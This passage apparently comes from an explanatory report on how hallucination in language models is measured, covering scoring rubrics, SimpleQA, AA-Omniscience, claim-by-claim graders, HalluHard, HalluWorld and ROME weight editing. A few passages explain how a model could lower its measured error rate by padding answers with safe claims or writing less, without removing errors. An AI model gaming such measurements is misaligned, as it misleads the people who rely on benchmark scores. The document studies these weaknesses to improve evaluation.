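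Earlier hallucination tests also penalized wrong answers, but most didn't mention the penalty in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the scoring, because a model cannot adapt to a penalty it has no information about. When the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a model that answers often outscores one that often declines. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model can score best under every penalty by adjusting how often it answers. Kalai and colleagues also want to add such instructions to the main benchmarks, because developers give little attention to separate hallucination tests.

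### What the *Nature* version adds

Co-author Santosh Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about Kalai and colleagues' preprint. The *Nature* version, published online on 22 April 2026, adds experiments and introduces the term "open rubric" for a question whose prompt states how the grader will score errors and abstentions. A "closed rubric" question omits the scoring rules.

An open rubric can express the same incentive in two ways. In the first, a wrong answer loses 3 points. In the second, an abstention gets 75% of the credit for a correct answer, and a wrong answer gets none. Under both, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. Kalai and colleagues mainly used the second wording because they found it simpler.

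They tested whether open rubrics would encourage a developer to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. The model answers a question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. In February 2026, the team ran four models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, with and without the technique. The shares of wrong answers below are each model's accuracy minus its score with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, so rounding may put them off by a point.

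| Model | Correct, closed rubric | Wrong, closed rubric | Correct, open rubric with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% |

Under a closed rubric, the technique cut wrong answers by a third to two-thirds but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared about an accuracy ranking would reject it. Under open rubrics, the technique raised every model's score at all four penalties tested (0, 1, 3 and 9).

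Abstaining makes no sense at zero penalty, so Kalai and colleagues instead had the model pick the better of its two answers there. The gains in the last column come from this choice, not from abstaining. The technique also scored better under closed rubrics, which hide the penalty, once wrong answers lost at least 1 point. The added benefit of stating the rubric is that the same system can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when they do.

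The models responded to the instructions by abstaining more as the target rose, in all cases but one, but they didn't abstain enough. Without the technique, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher.

An open rubric also reversed the ranking of two models. Under a closed rubric, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, by 20.6% to 16.0%. Under an open rubric that told both to guess, GPT-5-mini led by 21.8% to 20.2%. Its lower accuracy under the closed rubric had come from abstaining rather than from knowing less.

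These experiments show which system scores better under a given rule, but they don't show the larger claim, that developers would build more reliable models if leaderboards changed their rules. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a closed rubric better reflects ordinary use. A model might abstain correctly when a prompt mentions penalties but still guess confidently when someone simply asks a question. None of the three marks fits a hedged reply such as "I would guess 1912".

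Artificial Analysis (2025) agrees that tests should penalize made-up facts, but argues that attempts that might fail can be useful in other work, such as coding. This is a reason not to penalize errors heavily on every benchmark. If software tests catch a bad repair within seconds, a wrong attempt does little harm and the penalty should be small. The argument is compatible with stating the penalty, because the penalty in an open rubric can be zero.

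### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, and Wei, Karina and colleagues describe it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. People wrote the questions, each with a single short answer that a second person had to reach independently. One question asks in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. A model grades the responses.

Besides accuracy, Wei and colleagues recommended the share of attempted questions answered correctly and an F-score that combines this share with accuracy. The F-score is twice the number of correct answers divided by the total number of questions plus the number attempted. A scores 1,600/1,950, or 82%, and B scores 900/1,600, or 56%. If B guesses on the 400 questions it declined to answer, its F-score falls to 980/2,000, or 49%.

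The F-score therefore discourages wild guesses, but it still rewards fairly weak ones. One more guess raises the score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For B, that threshold is 28%. The threshold rises with the model's current score, regardless of how much harm a wrong answer does.

Small differences in set-up also change SimpleQA results. OpenAI's figures for o4-mini, quoted earlier, were 24% correct and 75% wrong. In the *Nature* run, which accessed the models through an outside service with default settings, o4-mini got 20.6% correct and 76.8% wrong. The gap was wider for the small GPT-5 model, which got 22% correct in OpenAI's report and 16% in the *Nature* run, mostly because it abstained more often in the latter. A four-point difference between two companies' reports may therefore be weak evidence of a difference between their models.

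Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found errors in some of SimpleQA's answer keys, along with near-duplicate questions and too many questions on a few topics. To make *SimpleQA Verified*, they cut the set to 1,000 questions, rechecked the answers against sources and revised the grader's instructions. When the benchmark was released in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F-score, 55.6%. Two months later, Google reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro when it announced the model. Readers can't tell from a single percentage like this how many questions a model answered wrongly and how many it declined to answer.

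### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, tests professional knowledge instead of trivia. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then filtered and revised them. For example, it replaced "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" with a version that specified a Privy Council case from 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because it tested knowledge of a web page rather than of Python. Artificial Analysis also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the questions were hard enough.

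The models answer without search or other tools. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, so the models know only part of the rubric. A grading model gives each response one of four marks: correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of a certain coke to one decimal place. The answer key gives 24.8, and an answer of "25" is marked partially correct.

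Artificial Analysis computes three figures from these marks. Accuracy is correct answers divided by all questions. The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, is correct minus incorrect answers, divided by all questions and multiplied by 100. The penalty for an incorrect answer is therefore 1, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. The hallucination rate is incorrect answers divided by all incorrect, partially correct and unattempted ones. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current results page, confirms that this denominator includes every response not marked correct.

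Reports of the results often mistake the hallucination rate for a share of all questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* divided 86 by 57 and concluded that the model produced 1.51 confident wrong answers for every correct one. But the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that the model did not get right. Out of 1,000 questions, GPT-5.5 would answer 570 correctly and about 370 wrongly (86% of 430), leaving about 60 partially correct or unanswered. Wrong answers would therefore make up 37% of the total, or 0.65 for every correct answer.

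Adding a model's accuracy to its hallucination rate can expose this mistake. If the sum is more than 100%, the two figures cannot be shares of the same total. The Decoder reported an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro and described it as a share of "all incorrect attempts". Taken literally, that definition would give nearly every model a rate of 100%.

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 at its high setting was more accurate, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. It answered about 49% of all questions wrongly, so its net score was about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%. It answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, and its net score of about −6 was higher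 than GPT-5's.

These results exposed a weakness in the net score. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty, which would lower the confidence target from 50% to 33%. In practice, even the model that refused most often attempted 42% of the questions.

Scores are much higher now. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy and so lowers most models' scores. Even on this harder set, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

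If version 1.1 keeps the published formulas, any two of accuracy, net score and hallucination rate determine the third. With an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, Fable 5.1 would answer about 22% of all questions wrongly and have a hallucination rate of about 69%. With a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, Carbon would answer about 59% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Argon is not in the top three on net score, so its accuracy must be below 50%.

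Which of these models is best depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. On 1,000 such questions, Fable 5.1 would give about 94 more correct answers than Carbon and about 174 more wrong ones. The two would tie if the scoring deducted 0.54 points for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 35%. Someone who can easily check the answers might prefer Fable 5.1, but Carbon is the better choice for anyone who has to act on them unchecked.

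### Wrong keys, equivalent answers and leaked questions

All these figures assume that the answer key is right. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's keys were wrong or otherwise faulty, which matters much more for a very good model than for one that misses half the questions. Suppose 30 of 1,000 keys are wrong and a model answers every question correctly. The grader will mark 30 of its answers wrong. That is 3% of all questions, but 100% of the questions not marked correct, because the model left none unanswered.

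Selecting hard questions makes this problem worse. A question with a wrong answer key looks very hard because models that answer it correctly are marked wrong. If a set of 6,000 questions has 120 wrong keys, or 2%, and its makers remove 2,000 questions that most models get right, almost all 120 will remain and make up about 3% of the new set. Anyone who filters questions by difficulty should recheck those that every strong model is marked wrong on, especially if the models give the same answer.

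Many correct answers also differ in wording from the key. AA-Omniscience instructs its grader to accept "Michelle" for Michelle Obama and "San Francisco" for "San Francisco, California", but to reject "1.5" for software version "1.5.0". Some of its examples conflict. For a company's earnings, "100.2 million" is correct when the key is "100 million", but in a similar question "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the key is 28. The instructions require numbers to match the key to its last significant figure, yet a height of 1.75 metres counts as correct when the key is 1.73.

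Graders also need a rule for hedged replies. In one example, a model asked who invented a thought experiment about fake barns replies that it does not know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Under the grader's instructions, this reply counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is correct. The rule stops models from earning points by listing candidates, but it also leaves some wrong guesses uncounted, as does Kim and colleagues' exclusion of hedged answers.

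The choice of grader can also change scores. Jackson and colleagues picked a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders more often than three alternatives did, including GPT-5. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved several of its grading checks to a newer model. Most models' scores on the overall Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points. Scores from before and after such a change are not strictly comparable.

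Questions can also leak into training data. SimpleQA's questions and answers are available online, so a model may have memorized them, and a high score would then be weak evidence that it knows anything else. Artificial Analysis published only 10% of AA-Omniscience's original questions and kept the rest private. If developers had trained on the published questions, their models should do better on those than on the private ones. Across 86 models tested on version 1.1, the average net score was 0.2 points lower on public questions than on private ones. This is good evidence that the public questions have not inflated scores in general. However, one or two models' scores could still be inflated without changing the average much, and the comparison would not detect a leak of the private questions.

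## Checking open-ended answers claim by claim

People often ask chatbots for long answers, such as a biography or an explanation of a legal rule. These answers may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, so marking the whole answer right or wrong would reveal little. Evaluators usually split the answer into claims, search for evidence on each one, have a grader compare the claim with the evidence, and divide the number of failed claims by the total. Choices made at each step can change the result.

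### Splitting an answer and adding up

Suppose a model writes this biography:

> Ada Lovelace was born in London in December 1815 and was the daughter of the poet Lord Byron. In 1843 she published notes on Charles Babbage's Difference Engine. She wrote most of them at night and corrected the proofs herself. She died in London in 1852, aged 37.

A grader compares the answer with a short encyclopedia entry and finds two errors. The answer gives the wrong machine (Lovelace's notes were about Babbage's Analytical Engine) and the wrong age at death (she died at 36). The entry contains nothing about when she wrote the notes or who corrected the proofs.

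If each sentence counts as one claim, the first is true, the second and fourth are false, and the third is unverifiable. A finer split produces 12 claims, with four in the first sentence (her birthplace, her birth date, her father and his profession), three in the second (that she published notes on a Babbage machine, which machine, and the year), two in the third, and three in the fourth (place, year and age). Two of the 12 are false and two are unverifiable.

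| | Four sentences | Twelve claims |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable claims count as acceptable | 50% (2 of 4) | 17% (2 of 12) |
| Unverifiable claims count as false | 75% (3 of 4) | 33% (4 of 12) |

The same text can therefore have a hallucination rate of 17% or 75% of claims. An evaluator who excludes unverifiable claims from the total would get 67% when counting whole sentences and 20% with the finer split.

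The finer split gives lower rates here because one error no longer makes a whole sentence count as false. In other texts, it can count the same error several times. If the biography had also claimed that Lovelace studied at Cambridge, at Trinity College, under a particular professor, the finer split would count one false belief as three false claims. Padding the biography with five more safe claims, such as that London is in England, would lower the rate from 17% to 12% (2 of 17) without removing either error.

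Splitting an answer into claims can also hide an error. Given "The company closed its Leeds office because sales had fallen", a grader might confirm the closure and the drop in sales separately without checking whether the drop in sales caused the closure. Each claim also has to make sense by itself, so the splitter has to replace a pronoun like "she" with a name like "Ada Lovelace" before anyone can search for evidence.

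### Finding the evidence

A full biography of Lovelace might settle who corrected the proofs, so whether a claim is unverifiable depends partly on where the evaluator looks. Many researchers use an automatic method from 2024 called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). For each claim, a model runs five Google searches in turn, reading the snippets after each one. It then decides whether the results support the claim.

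Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, point out that snippets are often not enough to check a claim. The evidence may be in a table, a footnote or a later section of the page, so SAFE can mark a true claim as unsupported. An ambiguous snippet can also make a false claim look supported.

The HalluHard benchmark prompts models to cite a source for their factual claims. The grader then checks whether each source exists and whether its contents support the claim. In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the model gives its details correctly, but SimpleQA's creators required answers that don't change over time. The source doesn't support the claim, so the claim counts as a hallucination.

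One model extracts the claims and another searches for evidence, in up to five rounds per claim. In each round, the second model gets five candidate sources and typically opens at most two web pages and one PDF. Software picks the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and GPT-5-mini compares the claim with them. If the comparison is inconclusive, a model that can search the web on its own checks the claim. This is more thorough than reading snippets, but the grader can still reject a supported claim if the software picks the wrong passages.

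### How wrong the grader can be

To test the grader, Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduate students to check more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The work took about ten hours, because the students had to understand the cited papers first. The table shows how often the students agreed with each other, and how often three automatic graders agreed with their consensus.

| | Whether the source exists | Whether it supports the claim |
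|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's grader | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's grader costs about a third as much as the OpenAI model with web search. It leads by only three percentage points on the harder check, or about four claims in 120, which is too few to show that it is more accurate. The sample also covers only one of the benchmark's four fields, so there is no agreement figure for legal or medical answers.

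Even a fairly good grader can distort a hallucination rate. Suppose it catches 90% of bad claims but also flags 10% of good ones. If the true share of bad claims is r, the grader will report

0.9r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.1 + 0.8r.

A model with a true error rate of 30% gets a reported rate of 34%, which is close enough for many purposes. A model with a true error rate of 2% gets a reported rate of 11.6%, and about five in six of its flagged claims are flagged wrongly. The grader also shrinks the gap between the two models from 28 points to about 22. Measuring a model that makes fewer errors therefore requires a more accurate grader.

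If the evaluator knows both error rates, they can correct the reported rate by subtracting 0.1 and dividing the result by 0.8. But estimating those error rates requires checking claims by hand. With 120 independent claims, an agreement rate of 88% has a margin of error of about six points, and claims from the same ten answers are not fully independent.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

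HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier verified set. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from paper abstracts and the medical ones from published guidelines, and experts reviewed all the questions. The tested model answers the opening question and then two follow-ups, which another model writes based on the conversation so far.

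To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used only 100 opening questions in each field except programming and checked up to five randomly chosen claims per answer. They argue that this fixed sample keeps models comparable even if one makes fewer claims. It prevents long answers from dominating the total, but a model can still lower its rate of bad claims by writing less and avoiding difficult details, because a random sample has, on average, the same share of bad claims as the full answer.

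Each programming answer gets a single verdict, because searching for a function on its own would wrongly show it as missing if the answer itself defined it. An answer fails if it contains an invented package, import, function or function argument. The table shows the share of bad claims in the first three fields and the share of bad answers in programming.

| Model | Average | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming |
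|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 53.8% | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

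These models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average, from 60% to 30%, but that average combines two kinds of total. In the three fields where the total is a number of claims, the average fell further, from 71% to 31%. In programming, search didn't help Opus at all.

On research questions, search reduced the share of Opus's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with content the source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. Nearly all the claims with a faulty reference also counted as unsupported, since a paper that doesn't exist can't support anything. Among the claims with a sound reference, about 74% were still unsupported without search and about 24% with it. A reader who only checks whether a cited paper exists would miss all of these unsupported claims.

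GPT-5.2 had even fewer faulty references with search (6.4%), but its content failures remained at 51.6%. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because GPT more often cited research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open from the links, while Claude cited more encyclopedia-like pages. Part of Claude's lead may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to read.

These rates include true claims with wrong citations, so they don't measure the share of statements that are false. Fan and colleagues define a hallucination as text that neither the model's learned knowledge nor the supplied documents support, and they use citations as a substitute for searching the training data. But a model can learn a fact without learning where it appeared. If it then cites the wrong source, a true claim that is grounded under their definition still fails. That error matters to a lawyer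 who has to cite cases in court, but a patient asking about a dose needs to know how often the dose is wrong, which HalluHard doesn't measure.

Hallucination rates also changed over the course of a conversation, which a single-turn test would miss. In the fields that require citations, rates rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the faulty references from the first turn reappeared. In programming, rates fell, perhaps because the questions narrowed from "build X" to "fix this function".

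Fan and colleagues also tested models on 350 short questions, partly to compare obscure real things with invented ones. The models tended to abstain when asked about invented artworks and papers, but were more likely to make things up about real artworks by little-known artists and real papers with few citations. Tests based on invented items, such as Bang and colleagues' nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore, can therefore make a model look more cautious than it is about obscure real subjects.

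### Tests with a known truth

An evaluator can avoid searching for evidence if a program already holds the truth. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, apply their reference-world definition to three kinds of world:

- Gridworlds are small maps with rooms, doors and objects, and sometimes fires or floods. The model reads a description of the map and answers questions such as how many objects a room contains. There are 839 questions across 33 levels.
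- The 350 chess questions start from real puzzle positions, to which a program usually adds 14 random legal moves. One type of question asks whether a piece is defended.
- The 529 terminal questions concern the command history of an AI agent doing software tasks on a Linux computer.

Some worlds contain misleading evidence. In one gridworld, a signpost contradicts what the model has observed. The conflict policy gives priority to observation, but even strong models partly followed the sign. In another test, an accurate notice board raised Claude Opus 4.6's hallucination rate from 28.4% to 42.0%.

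The table shows the share of questions that each of six models answered wrongly. In the chess column, the models received a diagram of the board without the usual one-line text notation for the position.

| Model | Gridworlds | Chess | Terminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| o3 | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% |
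| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% |
| GLM-5 | 14.3% | 56.9% | 26.3% |

The label "known by construction" fits the gridworlds and chess better than the terminals. GPT-5.4 wrote the terminal questions and their answers from records of what had changed on the computer. It also rated how answerable and difficult each question was, and Liu and colleagues kept only those it rated fully answerable and hard. A program marks the replies by fixed rules, but it can't correct any mistake GPT-5.4 made in the answer key.

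The thinking models also had a larger token limit in the terminal tests, 16,384 compared with 256 for the others. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the gap between the two groups as an upper bound on the real difference in ability. In chess, GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% with thinking to 48.3% without it.

Some of these mistakes are hallucinations only under a broad definition. If a model wrongly predicts that a move will put the king in check, its output is false about the chess world, so Liu and colleagues count it as a hallucination. Fan and colleagues would call it a reasoning error instead.

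It's uncertain how well the results carry over to ordinary use. In HalluWorld, the prompt usually contains the information the model needs, whereas many everyday questions require the model to recall facts. GPT-5.5 got 5% of the gridworld questions wrong but about 37% of the questions in AA-Omniscience, the test of professional knowledge. Even within HalluWorld, performance on one skill can differ greatly between settings. When the right response was that the evidence didn't settle the question, GPT-5.5 failed 0.1% of the time in gridworlds and 23.1% in terminals. The terminal result is probably more relevant to someone using a coding agent, since real command histories are long and messy. But because the questions were selected to be hard, 5.9% isn't an estimate of how often such an agent makes a false claim at work.

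### When the truth changes during the test

The facts behind questions about public services can change from one day to the next. In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity's staff marked by hand repeated answers to 22 questions, on topics ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged whether the answers were accurate, current, consistent, balanced on civic questions, and open about sources and uncertainty.

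The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

Asking a chatbot the same questions every day can find errors that a single test misses. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly on one day in five, a one-day test has an 80% chance of missing the problem. Seven daily tests would have a 79% chance of catching it if the days were independent. But asking 22 questions for 70 days, which produces 1,540 answers from each chatbot, still covers only the subjects of those 22 questions.

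The answer key also needs dates. Suppose a benefit rate changes after day 30, and a chatbot gives the old figure on all 70 days. Its answers are correct for the first 30 days and false for the next 40, so its hallucination rate is 57%. A grader using the original key throughout would report 0%, and one using the final key would report 100%. The chatbot would also get a perfect consistency score even though its answer should have changed, so consistency is a useful measure only while the correct answer stays the same.

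Full Fact also found that several chatbots gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. Claim-by-claim grading can miss this problem. Prescriptions, for example, are free in Scotland, but most adults under 60 in England pay for them. An answer might make ten claims about the price, how to pay and who is exempt, all true for England. A grader that checks them against English guidance would find no errors, but the answer would mislead a patient in Glasgow. To catch such omissions, an evaluator needs to list the points a good answer must include, as well as the claims the chatbot's answer makes.

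### Detectors that measure length

Checking claims by hand is slow, so researchers also build hallucination detectors. A detector scores how likely an answer is to be false, sometimes using only signals from the model, such as token probabilities. To test a detector, researchers need answers already labelled true or false. A quick way to label them is to measure how many words each answer shares with a reference answer.

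One such measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. It calculates what share of the answer and what share of the key this sequence makes up, and combines the two shares into one score (their harmonic mean). Suppose researchers label every answer with a score below 0.3 as a hallucination:

| Answer | Key | Score | Label | Actually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
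| "1843" | 1843 | 1.00 | Correct | Correct |
| "She published her notes on the Analytical Engine in 1843" | 1843 | 0.18 | Hallucination | Correct |
| "10 December 1816" | 10 December 1815 | 0.67 | Correct | False |

The second answer contains the right year, but the year is only one of its ten words, so its score is 2 × 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 + 1), or 0.18. The third answer has two of its three words right, so it passes even though the year of birth is wrong.

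A detector that flagged every answer of more than five words would match all three labels, but it would be right about the truth of only one of the three answers. A more complicated detector could also score well just because its signal rises with answer length. Before trusting a detector, researchers should test it against labels from people, or from a grader that has been checked against people, and see whether a word count does just as well.

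The share of false answers in the test set also affects how often a detector's alarms are right. Suppose a detector catches 90% of false answers and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If half the answers in the test set are false, 90% of its alarms are right. In a product where only 5% of answers are false, it will raise 45 correct alarms and 95 wrong ones per 1,000 answers, so 32% of its alarms are right.

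### When two benchmarks disagree

HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* ranked 37 models on hallucination control and put two versions of GPT-5 first and second, ahead of the Claude 4 Opus series. In November 2025, AA-Omniscience ranked Claude 4.1 Opus well ahead of GPT-5. Both rankings could be right, because the HKU test covered consistency with the context as well as factual errors.

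Benchmark results can also conflict because some benchmarks count correct answers and others count errors. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores from FACTS, a set of Google tests. The table shows three models' accuracy on the FACTS questions answered without search alongside their error rates on the HalluHard test and in Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA run.

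| Model | FACTS without search, correct | SimpleQA, wrong | HalluHard without search, bad claims or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 28% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5, thinking in HalluHard | 55.8% | 44% | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 30% | 60.0% |

Claude is 46 points behind Gemini on accuracy but roughly level with it on both measures of error. On SimpleQA, this is because Claude abstained on about a third of the questions.

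The gap on FACTS also depends on the task, which a single overall score does not show. Gemini led Claude by only about 11 points (83.8% to 73.2%) when the models could search the web, and by seven when they had to answer from a supplied text. GPT-5 came first on the supplied texts, with 69.6% to Gemini's 69.0%.

HalluWorld provides a rough check on whether models rank in the same order on different kinds of tests. For the 12 models with matching entries in the gridworld and terminal results, the rank correlation is 0.87, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Without Kimi K2.6, which drops from seventh to last, it is 0.96. But the models range from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5, and models that differ that much are easy to rank consistently. The order among similar models is less stable. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 is second in gridworlds and fourth in terminals, behind o3 and o4-mini.

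Even the same company can publish different figures for the same model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived versions of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. Astra's hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% and back, while the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. Astra's rate was 66% lower than Sol's with the original figures and 79% lower with the temporary ones.

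Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report on Astra didn't give the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether chance explains the change. If the test had 300 independent items, a rate of 4.2% would have a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 points, so a second run could produce 2% by chance. With 3,000 items, the margin would be about 0.7 points, and a drop to 2% would almost certainly mean that something in the set-up had changed.

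When two benchmarks disagree, one should therefore check first whether they count the same thing, treat abstentions alike and give the models the same tools, and then whether the gap is larger than the margin of error. If they still disagree, neither ranking reliably predicts how the models will rank on a third task. A law firm choosing between two systems would learn more from having a lawyer check 200 of each system's answers to the firm's own questions. If 20 of one system's answers were wrong, its error rate would be 10%, with a margin of about four points. That margin is small enough to distinguish the system from one with a 25% error rate, but not from one with a 12% error rate.

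## Rewriting one fact in the weights with ROME

When a model still names Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, an engineer with access to the weights can try to correct that one answer. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced a method for this called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single weight matrix and takes about two seconds per fact on GPT-2 XL. They built it mainly to test a theory about where models store facts, and they used an experiment called causal tracing to choose which matrix to change.

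### Causal tracing

Causal tracing damages a model's information about the subject of a sentence and then restores it piece by piece, to see which piece brings the right answer back. One of the prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". The software runs the model in three ways:

1. In the clean run, it records the vector at every token after every block. (Researchers call the blocks layers and usually number them from 0.)
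2. In the corrupted run, it adds random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens in "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, it keeps the noise but replaces the vector at one token and one layer with the clean version. The later layers then compute as usual.

The indirect effect of the restored vector is how much higher the probability of "Seattle" is in the restoration run than in the corrupted run. The software repeats the restoration for every token and layer, so a ten-token prompt on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, needs 480 restorations for each sample of noise. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) notes that these restorations account for most of the computation, but an engineer runs them only once per model, not for every edit.

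Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The right word had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted ones. Restoring the single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of what the noise had removed. (An appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0%, which would be a rise of only 6.5 points.)

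Restoring vectors near the top of the model at the prompt's last token also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model predicts the next token from there. The effect in the middle layers, at the subject's last token, was new. Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of the MLP layers and of attention separately to find out which produced it. Restoring a single MLP output made almost no difference, so they restored ten adjacent layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 points for attention.

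Meng and colleagues also restored vectors while holding the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in their corrupted state. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then no longer helped, so its effect had depended on the MLP layers above it. Holding attention fixed produced no similar change. They concluded that middle MLP layers look up properties of the subject while processing its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

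These are averages, and individual facts can differ. When GPT-2 XL recalled which company makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name. Similarly, only the first word of "Mitsubishi Electric" mattered when the model recalled where that company has its headquarters.

The tracing result also depends on how the experimenter damages the prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the tracing on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. They replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, instead of adding noise. With noise, the MLP effect peaked clearly around layer 16. With replaced subjects there was no clear peak, and the highest value was between a fifth and a half of the peak with noise. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings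 by giving it inputs unlike its training data. They also found that restoring several adjacent layers together produces a sharper peak than restoring each layer alone and adding up the effects. The height of the original peak is therefore partly a product of the method, though they don't claim that the peak is an illusion.

### The editing algorithm

ROME changes the second matrix, W, of one MLP layer. In GPT-2 XL, W turns a vector of 6,400 numbers into one of 1,600. ROME treats the 6,400 numbers as a key and the 1,600 numbers as the value stored under that key. To change a fact, it makes the subject's key retrieve a different value.

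To replace "Ilya Sutskever" with "Jakub Pachocki", the procedure would be:

1. **Compute the key, k.** Run the model on short texts that end in "OpenAI", record the input to W at the last token of the name, and average the results. Meng and colleagues used 20 texts with random openings of five or ten tokens, which the model had generated itself. The averaging makes the key depend less on whatever comes before the name.
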